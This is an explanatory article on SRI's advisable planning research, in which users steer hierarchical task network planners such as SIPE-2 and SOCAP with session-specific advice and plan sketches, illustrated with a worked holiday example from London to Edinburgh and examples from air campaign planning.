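# Advisable planning: steering automated planners with human advice and plan sketches

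## Why users of automated planners wanted to steer them

Advisable planning is a line of artificial intelligence (AI) research in which a user gives planning software advice about a plan, or sketches part of it, and the software fills in the rest. Karen Myers and her colleagues at SRI International, a research institute, began the work in the mid-1990s. They started from automated planners, programs that take a description of a situation and a set of goals and work out which actions would achieve those goals. Researchers had by then tried such programs on travel, mobile robots, brewery production and military campaigns, but few of the programs had regular users.

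### How a hierarchical planner builds a plan

SRI's planners use hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner starts with one or more abstract tasks, such as taking a holiday, that nobody can carry out in a single step. It also has a library of methods, which SRI's papers of the 1990s call operators. Each method describes one way to break a task into subtasks and the conditions under which it applies. The planner replaces each task with the subtasks of a method, then repeats this with the subtasks until only executable actions remain.

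A traveller in London wants a week's holiday in Edinburgh. The library has one method for the holiday task, with three subtasks: move from London to Edinburgh, stay in Edinburgh, and move back. It has three methods for moving between places, one each for air, land and water, following the travel examples in Myers's *Domain Metatheories* (2000).

| Method for "move from X to Y" | Applies when | Subtasks | Variables to fill |
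|---|---|---|---|
| By air | X and Y both have an airport | Get to the airport at X; fly; get from the airport into Y | Airline, two airports |
| By land | A road or railway connects X and Y | Buy a ticket; ride from X to Y | Train or bus company |
| By water | X and Y both have a port | Get to the port at X; sail; get from the port into Y | Ship, two ports |

Getting to the airport is also a move task, so the planner chooses again from the same three methods, and this time only the land method applies. The variables are placeholders for particular objects, and binding a variable means picking the object that fills it. In Myers's version, the air method has `location.1` and `location.2` for the two ends of the journey and `airline.1` for the carrier, while the sea method has `cruise-ship.1` for the carrier.

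The planner must therefore choose repeatedly which method to apply to a task and which object to bind to a variable. Even a small trip allows many plans. Suppose that all three methods work in both directions, that each has two possible carriers, and that Edinburgh has ten suitable hotels. That makes six ways out, six ways back and ten places to stay, or 360 plans, before anyone considers how to reach the airport. All 360 are legal, in that they follow from the library and violate no constraint. A traveller who is afraid of flying would reject 200 of them, but a planner given only the goal could return any of those 200.

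A classical planner, by contrast, has only a list of possible actions and searches for any sequence that reaches the goal. An HTN library encodes more of the solution in advance, and Georgievski and Aiello (2015), in a survey of the field, credit this for the speed and scalability of HTN planners on real-world problems. But it also limits the user, who seldom wrote the library, to the methods it contains. If it has no method for cycling to Edinburgh, the planner will never propose a bicycle. Researchers are still working on the problem of missing methods. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) start from a planner that queries ChatGPT to break a task down when no method applies, and they extend it to learn a general method from the answer.

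### SIPE-2 and the SOCAP demonstration

The first advisable planner ran on SIPE-2 (System for Interactive Planning and Execution), which David Wilkins developed at SRI during the 1980s. SIPE-2 has no built-in knowledge of any subject, so someone must first write in the objects, methods and constraints. It expands every goal at one level of detail, checks that the decisions so far are consistent, and then moves to the next level. It can also delay choosing a value for a variable. For example, it can require that an airline serve both cities, then wait to choose one until further constraints leave a single candidate.

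SIPE-2 reached a military audience through the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, a research programme that the US defence research agency (DARPA, for some years called ARPA) ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, by Jennifer Skidmore of Rome Laboratory, describes the aim as a new generation of tools for planning military operations, especially in a crisis, when staff have hours to find out whether a plan is feasible and revise it. Staff at US Transportation Command used the Initiative's first product, DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), in their daily work to edit and test deployment plans. The regional commanders' staffs, who produced the plans, still built them by hand. Skidmore wrote that no plan-generating system was in operational use anywhere in the military.

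SRI's attempt to change that was SOCAP (System for Operations Crisis Action Planning), a prototype that, as Wilkins and Desimone (1993), in *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning*, describe it, joined an extended SIPE-2 to a colour map display. SRI showed it in early 1992 at US Central Command in Tampa, Florida, and at the Pentagon. The goal in the demonstration was to protect the territory of a third-world country against its neighbours. SOCAP worked down from there in four levels:

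1. select a type of mission, such as deterrence or a show of force;
2. identify the threats and their locations;
3. select operations and major forces to counter each threat, and the places where those forces must arrive;
4. add the movements that would get them there.

The finished plans had about 100 to 200 actions. Desimone reports in *SOCAP* that the knowledge base behind them contained 50 to 100 operators, 200 to 250 classes and objects, and around 1,200 predicates (statements about the state of the world). For the demonstration, SRI also connected SOCAP to DART. After DART tested whether transport could support the plan, the demonstrators showed how changing the SOCAP plan at a high level could fix a shortfall that staff would otherwise have patched in the transport schedule.

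SOCAP gave its users a good deal of control. At each goal they could ask for the operators that would achieve it, and at each variable for the objects that satisfied the constraints, such as the infantry brigades fit for an operation. They could make all, some or none of the choices themselves, leaving the rest to the program, and could change this split from one level to the next. They could explore several plans side by side and back up when one failed. At the start they could enter general restrictions, such as a limit on troops in the country. Apart from those restrictions, though, users could steer the program only one decision at a time. A commander who wanted to keep one division away from the coast would have had to watch for every choice in which that division might come up.

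Desimone reports that SIPE-2's hierarchy was the feature that best suited military planning. Its levels matched the way military staffs plan well, and delayed the detail until the staff needed it. He lists more difficulties than strengths. SIPE-2 could not reason about time, so it could not use dates to settle a conflict over a resource. It assigned a separate friendly unit to every enemy threat, even where one larger force could have dealt with several small threats close together. The team also wanted SOCAP to prefer units already in the plan, which keeps troop numbers down. They could write this only as a rigid rule, but they needed to trade off several rules of thumb. Skidmore makes the related criticism that SIPE-2 accepted only hard constraints and, where a plan could not meet them all, could not relax the least important ones first. That limitation matters a great deal once users give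 advice, because people readily ask for more than a plan can deliver.

Some users wanted to change the planner's library of operators as well as choose from it. Most of the military planning staff who saw SOCAP kept asking how they could update its operators or write new ones. Desimone's team told them that this would require extensive facilities for checking each operator's preconditions and effects, and further tests to make sure that a new operator did not interfere with existing ones.

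All this is weak evidence about users. SRI had tried SOCAP on only one scenario, from the Armed Forces Staff College. Skidmore concludes that the demonstration proved AI planning can speed up crisis planning, but neither she nor Desimone reports how long staff took to plan or any comparison with plans that staff made by hand, and Skidmore's laboratory was paying for the project. Desimone's list of faults deserves more trust, since a developer has little to gain from it.

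### The black-box complaint

In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, Myers (1996) wrote that AI planners had traditionally operated as stand-alone black boxes that took a description of the domain and a set of goals and produced a plan. She said this design severely restricted what a user could do about the result. In 2000 she attributed the limited uptake of planners largely to the difficulty of using them. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) still named lack of user control as a major obstacle to adoption in commerce, the military and space.

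In Myers's account, users hold back from automated planners partly because they believe that good plans in complex domains require human creativity and experience. They also want to understand the plan. Even if a library captured every subtlety of a domain, she argues, people would often still want to take part, to be sure that they understood the plan's structure and how the planner had reached its decisions. Users can apply their experience only if the planner gives them a way to put it into the plan. But a planner could carry out every instruction without helping them understand the rest of the plan, so they also need a way to follow its decisions, including those on which they had no opinion.

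Myers adds the engineering argument that a fully automatic planner needs a complete and correct model of its domain, and that a small omission can leave it with no solution. A user who takes part in planning can share responsibility for the plan's validity and may help find the error in the library that kept the planner from finding a solution.

Myers cites no survey showing how widespread the complaint was. Gil and Myers (2001) report in *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems* that many user communities prefer interactive planning, but they were summarizing a workshop, and both had worked on such tools. Skidmore, who did not work at SRI, supports the claim for the military, writing that operational users wanted to be in charge and did not want a computer to tell them how to conduct a campaign. However, she lists this as one of several reasons the military did not use generative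 planners. Others were the planners' complexity and slowness, which better steering would not have removed.

SIPE-2 allowed interactive planning from the beginning, so "black box" is also a loose description of it. Skidmore thought it so flexible about what to display and what to choose that anyone but a SIPE expert could find it confusing, and SOCAP's builders wrote a separate interface to hide most of this flexibility. Military staff liked the map display because they think of war plans as arrows and circles on a map, whereas SIPE-2 draws a plan as a network of nodes. So the trouble with SIPE-2 was more that users had to control it in the planner's own terms, mostly one decision at a time, than that they lacked control.

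### Advice for a single session

*Advisable Planning Systems* (Myers, 1996) used "the metaphor of advice-taking" to give users control at a higher level. The metaphor comes from John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), a 1958 conference paper that proposed an "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in formal languages. Its problem domain was also travel planning. Researchers in that tradition came to treat advice as a way to add to what a program knows. If someone tells such a program that the ferry does not run in winter, it should draw the right conclusions from then on.

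Planning advice is narrower. Myers defines it as "session-specific recommendations on how tasks are to be accomplished", which cover the approaches to pursue and the objects to use. For example, "Go by train this time" applies to one planning session. It rules out most of the 360 plans for the Edinburgh trip without stating any fact about railways or changing the library. SRI's first system of this kind, the Advisable Planner, gave users a formal language for such recommendations and turned them into constraints on the planner's choices of methods and bindings. According to *CPEF* (Myers 1999), users directed the planning at a high level while SIPE-2 managed the details. Users could also start with part of a plan. *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers 1997) describes software that completes a partial outline, which may span several levels of abstraction.

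This kind of advice lasts only for the session, so bad advice does no lasting damage and doesn't need the tests that Desimone thought a new operator would need. But it can only select among plans that the library already allows, so it would not have satisfied the staff who wanted to write their own operators. SRI's later PASSAT system, which Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) designed to augment human planning skills, let users build the plan themselves.

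These systems left people in charge of their plans if users could say what they wanted, the plan followed their advice, and they knew and accepted what the planner decided in the parts they left open. The traveller to Edinburgh may be able to ask for a train but not for a holiday that feels unhurried. If one piece of advice conflicts with another, or with the library, the planner must drop something or return no plan. A traveller who asks only for the train also leaves the choice of hotel to the planner, which may follow the advice exactly and still book a room an hour's bus ride from the station. Proofs and computer experiments can test whether a plan follows its advice, but researchers have to ask travellers whether they noticed the choice of hotel and minded it.

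## A formal language for advice about roles and methods

A planner can follow the advice "go by train this time" only if the word "train" is linked to particular methods and objects in its library. The library records when the air method applies and which subtasks it produces, but not that a traveller would call it flying. Myers therefore added a second layer, the domain metatheory, which labels the methods and their variables in terms that matter to users, who then give their advice in those terms.

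SIPE-2 already let users make choices one by one, but Myers (2000), in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, considers this too fine-grained for most users. Her report describes a prototype for planning air campaigns whose demonstration plans ran to several thousand nodes. A single piece of advice can cover every node of a certain kind.

### Features, roles and activities

A feature is a label that distinguishes a method from other methods for the same task. In the travel library, the three methods for moving between places have the features Air, Land and Water. Unlike a precondition, a feature does not by itself limit where the planner can use a method. The air method has a precondition that requires an airport at each end, which rules out some trips. If someone deleted only the feature Air, the planner would still find the same 360 plans for the week in Edinburgh.

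Myers groups related features into categories. The excerpt she published from her travel metatheory has six:

| Feature category | Features |
|---|---|
| Vacation-Scope | Overseas, National, Regional |
| Accommodation | Hotel, Motel, Camp |
| Transport-Media | Air, Land, Water |
| Land-Transport-Mode | Auto, Bus, Shuttle, Taxi, Train, Limo |
| Transit-Ownership | Public, Private |
| Transit-Capacity | Solo, Shared |

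Some categories allow a method only one feature, so no method is both Public and Private. Others allow more than one, so a method that combines a flight with a bus ride could be both Air and Land. A method can also have features from several categories. A method for an ordinary train journey would be Land, Train, Public and Shared, and a user could refer to it by any of these. "Public" would also cover the methods for buses, ferries and scheduled flights, including any the user did not know were in the library. Myers also ranks features and objects by measures such as comfort. *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases* (Myers and Lee, 1999) used these rankings to produce deliberately varied plans, but the advice language leaves them out.

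Roles label variables in the same way. A role is the capacity in which a method uses an object. For instance, the variables `airline.1` and `cruise-ship.1` both have the role Carrier, so a user can ask for a particular carrier by role, without looking up the variable in each method.

Myers builds two kinds of description from these labels. A role-fill describes what should fill a role. It can name one object, such as the Ritz, or list attributes that the object must have or must lack. An activity is an abstract description of a task, made up of features and role-fills. For example, going by rail from London to Edinburgh becomes an activity with the features Land and Train, and with role-fills that make London the Origin and Edinburgh the Destination. Since an activity names no particular method, it can match several.

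### The two kinds of advice

Role advice requires or forbids certain objects in a role. Method advice requires or forbids a kind of approach. Myers gives a template for each:

```
<Use/Don't use> <object> in <role> for <context-activity>
<Use/Don't use> <advised-activity> for <context-activity>
```

The choice between "use" and "don't use" is the polarity of the advice. The context activity describes the tasks to which the advice applies. Two of Myers's travel examples fit the templates as follows:

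| Part | "Stay in 3-star ensuite hotels while vacationing in Scotland" | "Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart" |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Role advice | Method advice |
| Polarity | Use | Don't use |
| Context activity | Feature Vacation; Scotland as Location | Moves whose Origin and Destination are cities less than 200 miles apart |
| What the user advises | As Accommodation, an object of the class 3-star-hotel with ensuite facilities | An activity with the feature Air |

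The rule about flights requires more than features and roles, because "less than 200 miles apart" describes a relation between two cities, not an attribute of either. Myers allows for this by building the advice language partly on the language of the underlying library. Advice can refer to distances between cities if the library records them; otherwise, someone must add them before a user can give this advice.

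An advised activity can have role-fills of its own. Myers's example is "Find a package bike tour starting in Athens for the vacation in Greece", which specifies a method with the features Bike and Package, and Athens as the Start-Location. Role advice can also forbid things, as in her rule that layovers on domestic flights must not exceed 90 minutes.

The air campaign prototype also came with role and method advice. "Use F-15Cs to man all point-defense CAPs over airfields" fits the template for role advice, specifying one type of fighter for the combat air patrols (CAPs) that protect airfields. "Disable SAMs by attacking launchers directly" is method advice for any task of disabling surface-to-air missiles. These examples suggest that the templates are useful beyond holiday planning, though SRI's own staff prepared them for a demonstration rather than recording requests from commanders.

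Myers presents her examples in English and writes that they are easy to map to the structured form. That may be so for someone who knows the metatheory, but for other users SRI built editors. The prototype's editor, which used software from the University of Southern California, offered a menu of phrases from a grammar of valid advice. To ask for an attack on enemy air defences in one area, the user chose "Breach IADS at" (integrated air defence systems) and then picked a sector from the next menu. This prevented users from entering advice that the planner could not interpret, but someone had to write the grammar, and users could give only the advice it covered. SRI had earlier built an interface that accepted natural language, but only for travel planning.

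### When a plan satisfies advice

Myers lists a formal semantics for advice among the main contributions of her 1996 paper. Such a semantics must define when a plan satisfies a piece of advice, which depends on how the planner arrived at the plan as well as on the actions in it.

The tasks in an HTN plan form a tree, with the original task at the top and the executable actions at the bottom. Myers matches an activity to a subtree, which she calls a plan wedge. The root must have the activity's features, and the tasks below it must satisfy the activity's role-fills. In the Scottish example, the root is the holiday task, whose method has the feature Vacation. The planner picks the hotel further down, when it expands the task of staying in Edinburgh. The advice still covers that choice because it lies within the subtree.

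With activities defined in this way, the advice amounts to a test on the subtrees that match its context:

- If role advice says "use", the objects in the given role must fit the description.
- If role advice says "don't use", no object in that role may fit it.
- If method advice says "use", the planner must have handled the task with an approach that matches the advised activity.
- If method advice says "don't use", it must not have done so.

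Two plans with the same actions can therefore differ in whether they satisfy the advice. In SOCAP, a deterrence mission and a show of force might both lead to the same brigade sailing to the same port. If a commander had advised the planner to use deterrence, only the plan derived from a deterrence mission would comply. Myers allows for such cases when she describes advice as constraining "both the desired solution and the refinement decisions" that lead to it. Constraining the refinement decisions is useful if the commander cares about the purpose of a movement, but someone who sees only the list of movements cannot check whether the planner followed the advice.

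The user also has to choose the context carefully. "Go by train on this holiday" could mean that at least one journey should be by train or that every journey should be. To require the train for every journey, the user makes the journeys the context, rather than the whole holiday, so that the test applies to each journey.

If no task in a plan matches the context of a piece of advice, the plan satisfies that advice. For example, London and Edinburgh are more than 300 miles apart, so a plan can include a flight between them and still satisfy Myers's 200-mile rule. Likewise, the advice about Scottish hotels has no effect on a holiday in Wales. Logicians call such a condition vacuously true because it applies to every task of a certain kind and the plan has no such tasks.

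For most prohibitions this is what the user wants. But a positive recommendation can be misleading. A commander who advises using F-15Cs for patrols over airfields probably expects the plan to contain such patrols. One plan in the air campaign demonstration instead put barrier patrols along the whole border, to defend against many threats from few places. A plan that relied only on barrier patrols would satisfy the advice without including any patrols over airfields. "Use X for Y" does not tell the planner to include Y. To ensure that the plan includes Y, the user has to set it as a goal, put it in a plan sketch, or give further advice that leads the planner to it.

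The prototype printed the text of a plan node in pink if advice had affected a decision about it. A user could click on a node to see which advice had influenced it, or choose a piece of advice to highlight all the nodes it had affected. If no nodes were highlighted, the user had reason to suspect that the advice's context had never arisen.

### How strict enforcement works

Under strict enforcement, the planner treats all advice as hard constraints. Myers's approach adds constraints that restrict the planner to methods and objects whose labels are compatible with the advice. These constraints apply during the search, so the planner can reject an unwanted option before working out its details.

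Suppose that the traveller to Edinburgh gives two pieces of advice: don't fly between London and Edinburgh, and stay in a three-star ensuite hotel while on holiday in Scotland. Suppose also that three of the ten hotels meet the description. Planning then goes roughly as follows:

1. The planner starts with the holiday task. Its method has the feature Vacation and its location is in Scotland, so it matches the context of the hotel advice. Any object that fills the Accommodation role below this task must now be a three-star hotel with ensuite rooms.
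2. The planner breaks the holiday into the journey out, the stay and the journey back.
3. For the journey out, all three methods meet their preconditions. The journey matches the context of the advice about flying, so the planner discards the method with the feature Air. It never considers airlines or how to reach the airport.
4. For the stay, the constraint from step 1 leaves three hotels to choose from.
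5. For the journey back, the planner discards the air method again.
6. If a task has no permitted method left, or a variable has no permitted object, the planner goes back and changes an earlier choice. If every alternative fails, it returns no plan.

The example is simpler than real planning in one respect. Both cities are given from the start, so the planner can check immediately whether a journey matches the context. If the destination had not yet been chosen, the planner could not check whether a flight would break Myers's 200-mile rule. It would have to keep the rule and apply it once both cities were known.

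Each further piece of advice reduces the number of plans. The table adds two pieces of advice to the traveller's original two and keeps the original example's assumption that every method has two possible carriers. For travel by land, these are a train company and a bus company.

| Advice, added one piece at a time | Ways out | Ways back | Hotels | Plans left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 10 | 360 |
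| Don't use Air between London and Edinburgh | 4 | 4 | 10 | 160 |
| Use a three-star ensuite hotel as Accommodation for the holiday in Scotland | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Use the train company as Carrier for travel by Land between London and Edinburgh | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Use Land between London and Edinburgh | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The advice about the train company rules out the bus only if the planner has chosen to go by land, so the traveller could still go by sea. The traveller needs the last piece of advice, which is method advice, to rule out the ship.

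Now suppose that no hotel in Edinburgh has both three stars and ensuite rooms. The planner returns no plan, even though 160 legal plans avoid flying and many travellers would accept one of them. Strict enforcement gives the planner no way to treat the bathroom as less important than the flight. In *Planning with Conflicting Advice*, Myers (2000) developed two ways to plan when the planner cannot follow all the advice.

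### What the proof of the algorithm covers

Myers describes her 1996 algorithm for planning with advice as "sound and complete", meaning that every plan it returns is legal and satisfies all of the advice, and that it finds such a plan whenever one exists. HTN researchers had only recently begun to hold their planners to this standard. In *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), Erol, Hendler and Nau wrote that no one had yet presented a clear and concise HTN algorithm with both properties. They defined a formal syntax and semantics for HTN planning and used them to prove that their own algorithm was sound and complete.

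A planner that filters its options can be unsound or incomplete. If it checked the context of the 200-mile rule only once, before it knew the destination, it would be unsound because it might allow a short flight. If it rejected every flight of unknown length to be safe, it would be incomplete because some of those flights would turn out to be longer than 200 miles. If a complete algorithm has searched all the alternatives and found no plan, the library contains none that satisfies the advice, and the user should change the library or the advice. The result alone does not identify which piece of advice to drop.

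Soundness and completeness don't depend on speed. A program that generated all 360 plans and then discarded those that broke the advice would also be sound and complete. Filtering during the search should save work by removing the air method before the planner expands it, but measuring how much requires experiments.

The software also differs from the algorithm. SIPE-2, which did the searching for the Advisable Planner, uses heuristics (rules of thumb) to reduce that work. According to Myers's report on the air campaign prototype, efficiency was one of the main goals of SIPE-2's design, unlike in most AI planning research. A proof about an algorithm applies to a program only if the program searches as the proof assumes. If one of SIPE-2's shortcuts skipped a valid plan, the Advisable Planner could report failure where the algorithm would have succeeded.

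A larger limitation is that the proof cannot establish that the advice captures what the user meant. Suppose the traveller had asked to use the train company for all travel by land, without mentioning the two cities. The sea method starts with a journey by land to the port. If no train goes there, the planner must reject the sea route, even though the traveller meant the advice only for the main journey.

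The outcome can also depend on how the library represents a trip. Suppose an airline flies from London to Edinburgh with a stop in Manchester, so that each leg is less than 200 miles. The 200-mile rule forbids both legs if the library represents them as separate moves between cities, but does not apply if the library represents them as one move from London to Edinburgh. A traveller who dislikes short flights presumably dislikes both legs either way, but would have to know the library to predict what the planner will do.

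The proof also does not show that the plan is good. Three plans remain in the last row of the table, one for each hotel. All three satisfy the advice, so the algorithm is correct whichever it returns, even if the hotel in that plan is next to an all-night building site. The traveller can exclude that hotel by giving more advice, but only after noticing the problem.

### The cost of another knowledge base

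Myers concedes that describing a domain fully already takes much time and money, and that the description has to keep growing as the domain changes. She therefore asks whether it is practical to require someone to write a metatheory as well. She answers that usable planning tools need this further layer of knowledge however much time and money it takes, and that three things limit how much is needed.

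Mistakes in the metatheory do less harm than mistakes in the library. A wrong precondition can make the planner miss every solution or produce a plan that nobody could carry out, but a wrong feature can do neither, because features do not affect which plans are legal. Myers acknowledges that missing features may prevent the planner from satisfying as much of the advice as possible, but writes that the planner will still return some solution whenever the problem has one.

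She is right about legality, which her definition of features guarantees. But her assurance that the user will still get a plan doesn't hold under strict enforcement, which returns no plan when the planner cannot satisfy all the advice. If someone forgot to label the land method as Land, a traveller who asked to go by land would get no plan, even if trains were available. The assurance fits more relaxed enforcement, where the planner may disregard advice.

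Prohibitions raise a worse problem. If someone forgot to label the air method as Air, a planner told not to fly could still return a flight and count the advice as satisfied. The plan would be legal, but it would not suit a traveller who is afraid of flying. Myers acknowledges that inaccurate labels may lead to "unexpected solutions", but for a user who relies on a prohibition, these can be as serious as an error in the library. Users who rely on prohibitions should therefore check the labels about as carefully as the preconditions.

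Myers also expects a good metatheory to be a natural by-product of careful modelling. An author who writes several methods for the same task must have some idea of how they differ. An editing tool could require the author to record the difference as a feature before it accepted a new method. The expectation is plausible for a distinction like Air, Land and Water, which is the reason for having three methods.

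The labelling also looks manageable. SOCAP has at most 100 operators, so with six feature categories, as in the travel excerpt, assigning features would have taken no more than 600 decisions, besides labelling the variables with roles. That is tedious, but much less work than building the rest of SOCAP's knowledge base.

Choosing the categories is harder. Myers writes that no metatheory is the correct one and that different communities of users may care about different properties. Her travel excerpt has nothing on step-free access, for example, which a traveller in a wheelchair would want to mention first. An author who can walk may write several careful methods for rail travel without thinking of it. Modelling produces, as a by-product, the distinctions that matter to the author, but someone still has to find out which ones matter to users.

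SRI's air campaign work provides some evidence of how much work it takes to reuse this knowledge in a new scenario. In 1998, Myers's team moved its prototype from a fictional war in the western United States and Mexico to one on a small island. Adapting the knowledge bases took four to five person-days, much of it spent on grouping targets into networks. To the team's surprise, the operators needed no changes, although they had been written for a campaign over a large land mass. Features describe operators, so they probably needed few changes either. The team did have to adapt the advice editor to the new geography, and it extended the grammars to allow a broader range of advice. Myers doesn't say how long that work took, or how long it took to write the original metatheory. Both scenarios were also air campaigns, so the figure of a few days doesn't indicate how much work a new field would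 take.

Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, also address the effort of encoding this kind of knowledge. They worked on programs that offer a user several different plans for the same problem. They write that plans that differ in domain-specific ways have more practical value but may require substantial knowledge engineering. They reduce that effort by putting a small amount of domain knowledge into a formula for the distance between two plans. An advice language would still need labels, because a user who wants to forbid flying must have some way to refer to it. The labels can also be used for more than advice. Myers and Lee used a metatheory to vary plans, and Myers proposed using one to summarize them, with sentences such as "United was chosen as Carrier for all air transportation".

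Myers also argues that users who take part in planning can make up for gaps in what the software knows. With the metatheory, they can do this only if they notice when a label is wrong or missing. If a wrong label made the planner apply advice where it shouldn't, the pink text in SRI's prototype would help, since the user could click on the node and see which advice had affected it. A missing label is harder to spot, because the flight that the planner should have rejected would appear in ordinary black text, like every other node the advice hadn't affected.

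## A formal account of completing and repairing plan sketches

Myers describes plan sketches as the Advisable Planner's second form of guidance. The user outlines individual tasks that the plan must include, and the planner builds the plan around them. Putting a patrol over an airfield in the sketch therefore ensures that the plan contains one, which advice to use F-15Cs for such patrols doesn't do.

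### What a sketch contains

Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, define a sketch as a collection of tasks that may be only partly specified and may come from different levels of the plan hierarchy. For example, a traveller in London might write down two tasks:

- ride a train from London to Edinburgh;
- stay in Edinburgh.

The train ride is an executable action from the bottom of the plan tree, although the traveller has not named a company or a time. The stay is an abstract task that the planner still has to break down. The sketch leaves out everything between these levels, including the journey that the ride belongs to. It also leaves out the holiday, which is the task at the top of the tree.

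Advice to go by train can apply to every journey in a plan, whereas a sketched train ride covers only one, so the planner may still send the traveller home by ship. Advice also depends on the labels in the domain metatheory, while a sketch consists of tasks already in the library. Finally, advice has no effect until the planner has a goal, but a user can sketch a plan without stating the goal, and the planner must then infer it from the tasks.

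In practice people want to use both sketches and advice. Myers gives the example of a planner that lets a traveller outline a trip by listing the places to visit, the times and the overall cost, and then fills in the details. She writes that most people want much more influence, down to the mode of transport for each leg, the carriers and the type of accommodation. The outline determines what the trip includes, and advice narrows how the planner completes it.

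### From the sketched tasks up to a goal

Myers describes the method in *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* as having two phases. The first uses abductive plan recognition to formulate sets of goals that the user may have intended. The second, a refinement phase, generates complete plans that achieve those goals and comply with the sketch.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles is reasoning abductively, and can be wrong even if every observation is correct, because something else may have caused the rash. By contrast, a valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion. Myers's recognition phase is abductive because it takes the sketched tasks as given and looks for goals that would explain why someone wants them.

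*Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017) defines the knowledge that such a search needs as a plan library, a triple ⟨*B*, *C*, *R*⟩, where *B* is a set of basic actions, *C* a set of complex actions and *R* a set of refinement methods. Each method has the form *c* → (*τ*, *O*), where *c* is a complex action, *τ* lists the actions it breaks down into, and *O* is a partial order that fixes which of them must come before others. An HTN planner applies these methods from left to right, replacing *c* with *τ*, whereas recognition applies them from right to left. If a sketched task appears in *τ*, then *c* is a possible reason for it.

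Suppose that the travel library also has a method for attending a conference, with five subtasks: register, move to the city, stay there, attend the sessions, and move back. Recognition for the two-task sketch then goes roughly as follows:

1. Riding a train appears in the land method for moving between places, so the ride could be part of a move from London to Edinburgh.
2. Moving to another city appears in the method for a holiday and in the method for a conference. The traveller starts in London, so the move would be the outward journey of either trip.
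3. Staying in a city appears in the same two methods.
4. A holiday in Edinburgh therefore explains both tasks, and so does a conference in Edinburgh.

A traveller could also have both goals, with the train ride belonging to the holiday and the stay to the conference. Myers's method allows for this by looking for sets of goals. *Sequential Plan Recognition* similarly assumes that an agent may choose several goals and carry out a separate plan for each. But a search that allows any number of goals can always add one more, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Goldman and Geib (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, trace much of the field to a 1986 article by Henry Kautz and James Allen, who treated recognition as a graph-covering problem in which the program looks for the fewest top-level plans that account for everything observed. By that criterion, a single trip would be a better explanation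 than two. Kautz and Allen formalized the approach with McCarthy's circumscription, a logic for assuming no more than the facts require.

That preference doesn't decide between the holiday and the conference, since each is a single goal. Appelt and Pollack (1992), in *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, attach weights to inferences so that a program can compare explanations of the same behaviour. Goldman and Geib's theory is also abductive, but uses probabilities. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who use a planner for trips to Edinburgh are going on holiday and 20 per cent to a conference. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the holidaymakers and 60 per cent of the conference-goers would write this sketch. Out of every 100 users, 24 holidaymakers (80 × 0.3) and 12 conference-goers (20 × 0.6) would write it. A holiday is twice as likely, but a planner that always assumed a holiday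 would be wrong for one in three of the people who wrote the sketch.

Software that completes sketches can avoid this error more easily than most recognition software can. Much research on plan recognition concerns programs that must infer a person's purpose by observing their actions. *Sequential Plan Recognition*, for example, describes tools that help teachers understand what students are doing with educational software. A person who sketches a plan wants the software to understand it and can answer questions, so the software has little reason to guess.

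PASSAT, SRI's later system, leaves this choice to the user. According to Myers and colleagues, it generates possible expansions of a sketch, and the user may continue planning with any of them. In the Edinburgh example, the software would find the holiday and the conference, and the traveller would pick one.

### From the goal down to a complete plan

Refinement works like ordinary HTN planning, except that the result must contain every sketched task. If the goal is a holiday, the planner must use the land method with a train for the journey out, because no other choice would include the sketched ride. The sketched stay fills the holiday's second subtask. The sketch leaves the hotel and the way home open, so the planner chooses them.

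With the numbers from the original example, the sketch leaves one outbound option, six return options and ten hotels, or 60 holiday plans instead of 360. If the library has one conference in Edinburgh and one way to register for it, the sketch also fits 60 conference plans, so leaving the goal unstated doubles the number of completions to 120. In general, the number of completions is the sum, over all candidate goals, of the number of plans that achieve the goal and contain the sketch.

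A longer sketch doesn't always help with both kinds of choice. If the traveller adds a train ride home and names a hotel, only one holiday plan and one conference plan remain. These additions settle the transport and accommodation but give no further indication of the trip's purpose. A single task that belongs to only one of the goals, such as attending the sessions, would have settled the purpose, but someone who doesn't know which goals the library contains is unlikely to know which task that is.

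Longer sketches also make recognition harder. If each of *n* sketched tasks could fit into *k* places in the library, there are up to *k*ⁿ combinations to consider. With three places for each task, there are up to 243 combinations for five tasks and 59,049 for ten, although the planner would rule out many early because they conflict. Each additional task therefore tends to reduce the planner's top-down work but increase its bottom-up work.

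SRI's closest timing covers only the downward refinement from objectives to a plan. Myers reports that the air campaign prototype took less than a minute to refine its objectives through 17 levels into one of its large plans, which suggests that refinement was fast enough for interactive use by the late 1990s. The user gave that system its objectives, so the timing does not include any search for an unstated goal.

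More recent research has brought the two directions closer together. In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues treat recognition as an HTN planning problem, which lets researchers use existing fast planners. This suggests that a single search could find both a goal and a plan that contains the sketched tasks. The sketch would still be ambiguous, because a planner that stops at its first solution might find the holiday and never consider the conference.

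### Why the 1997 method needs a valid sketch

Let Comp(*S*, *L*) be the set of legal plans from a library *L* that contain every task in a sketch *S*. The sketch is valid if this set is not empty, meaning that the library can extend it to at least one legal plan. Adding a task to the sketch never enlarges the set, and adding a method to the library never shrinks it.

The 1997 method assumes a valid sketch because both of its phases depend on the library. If the traveller sketches a bicycle ride from London to Edinburgh, recognition cannot connect the ride to a goal because no method in the library includes cycling. Recognition can also find a goal when every method between that goal and the sketch has a condition that does not hold. In both cases the set of completions is empty, so the planner returns no plan. As under strict enforcement, the user cannot tell from the failure alone what caused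 it.

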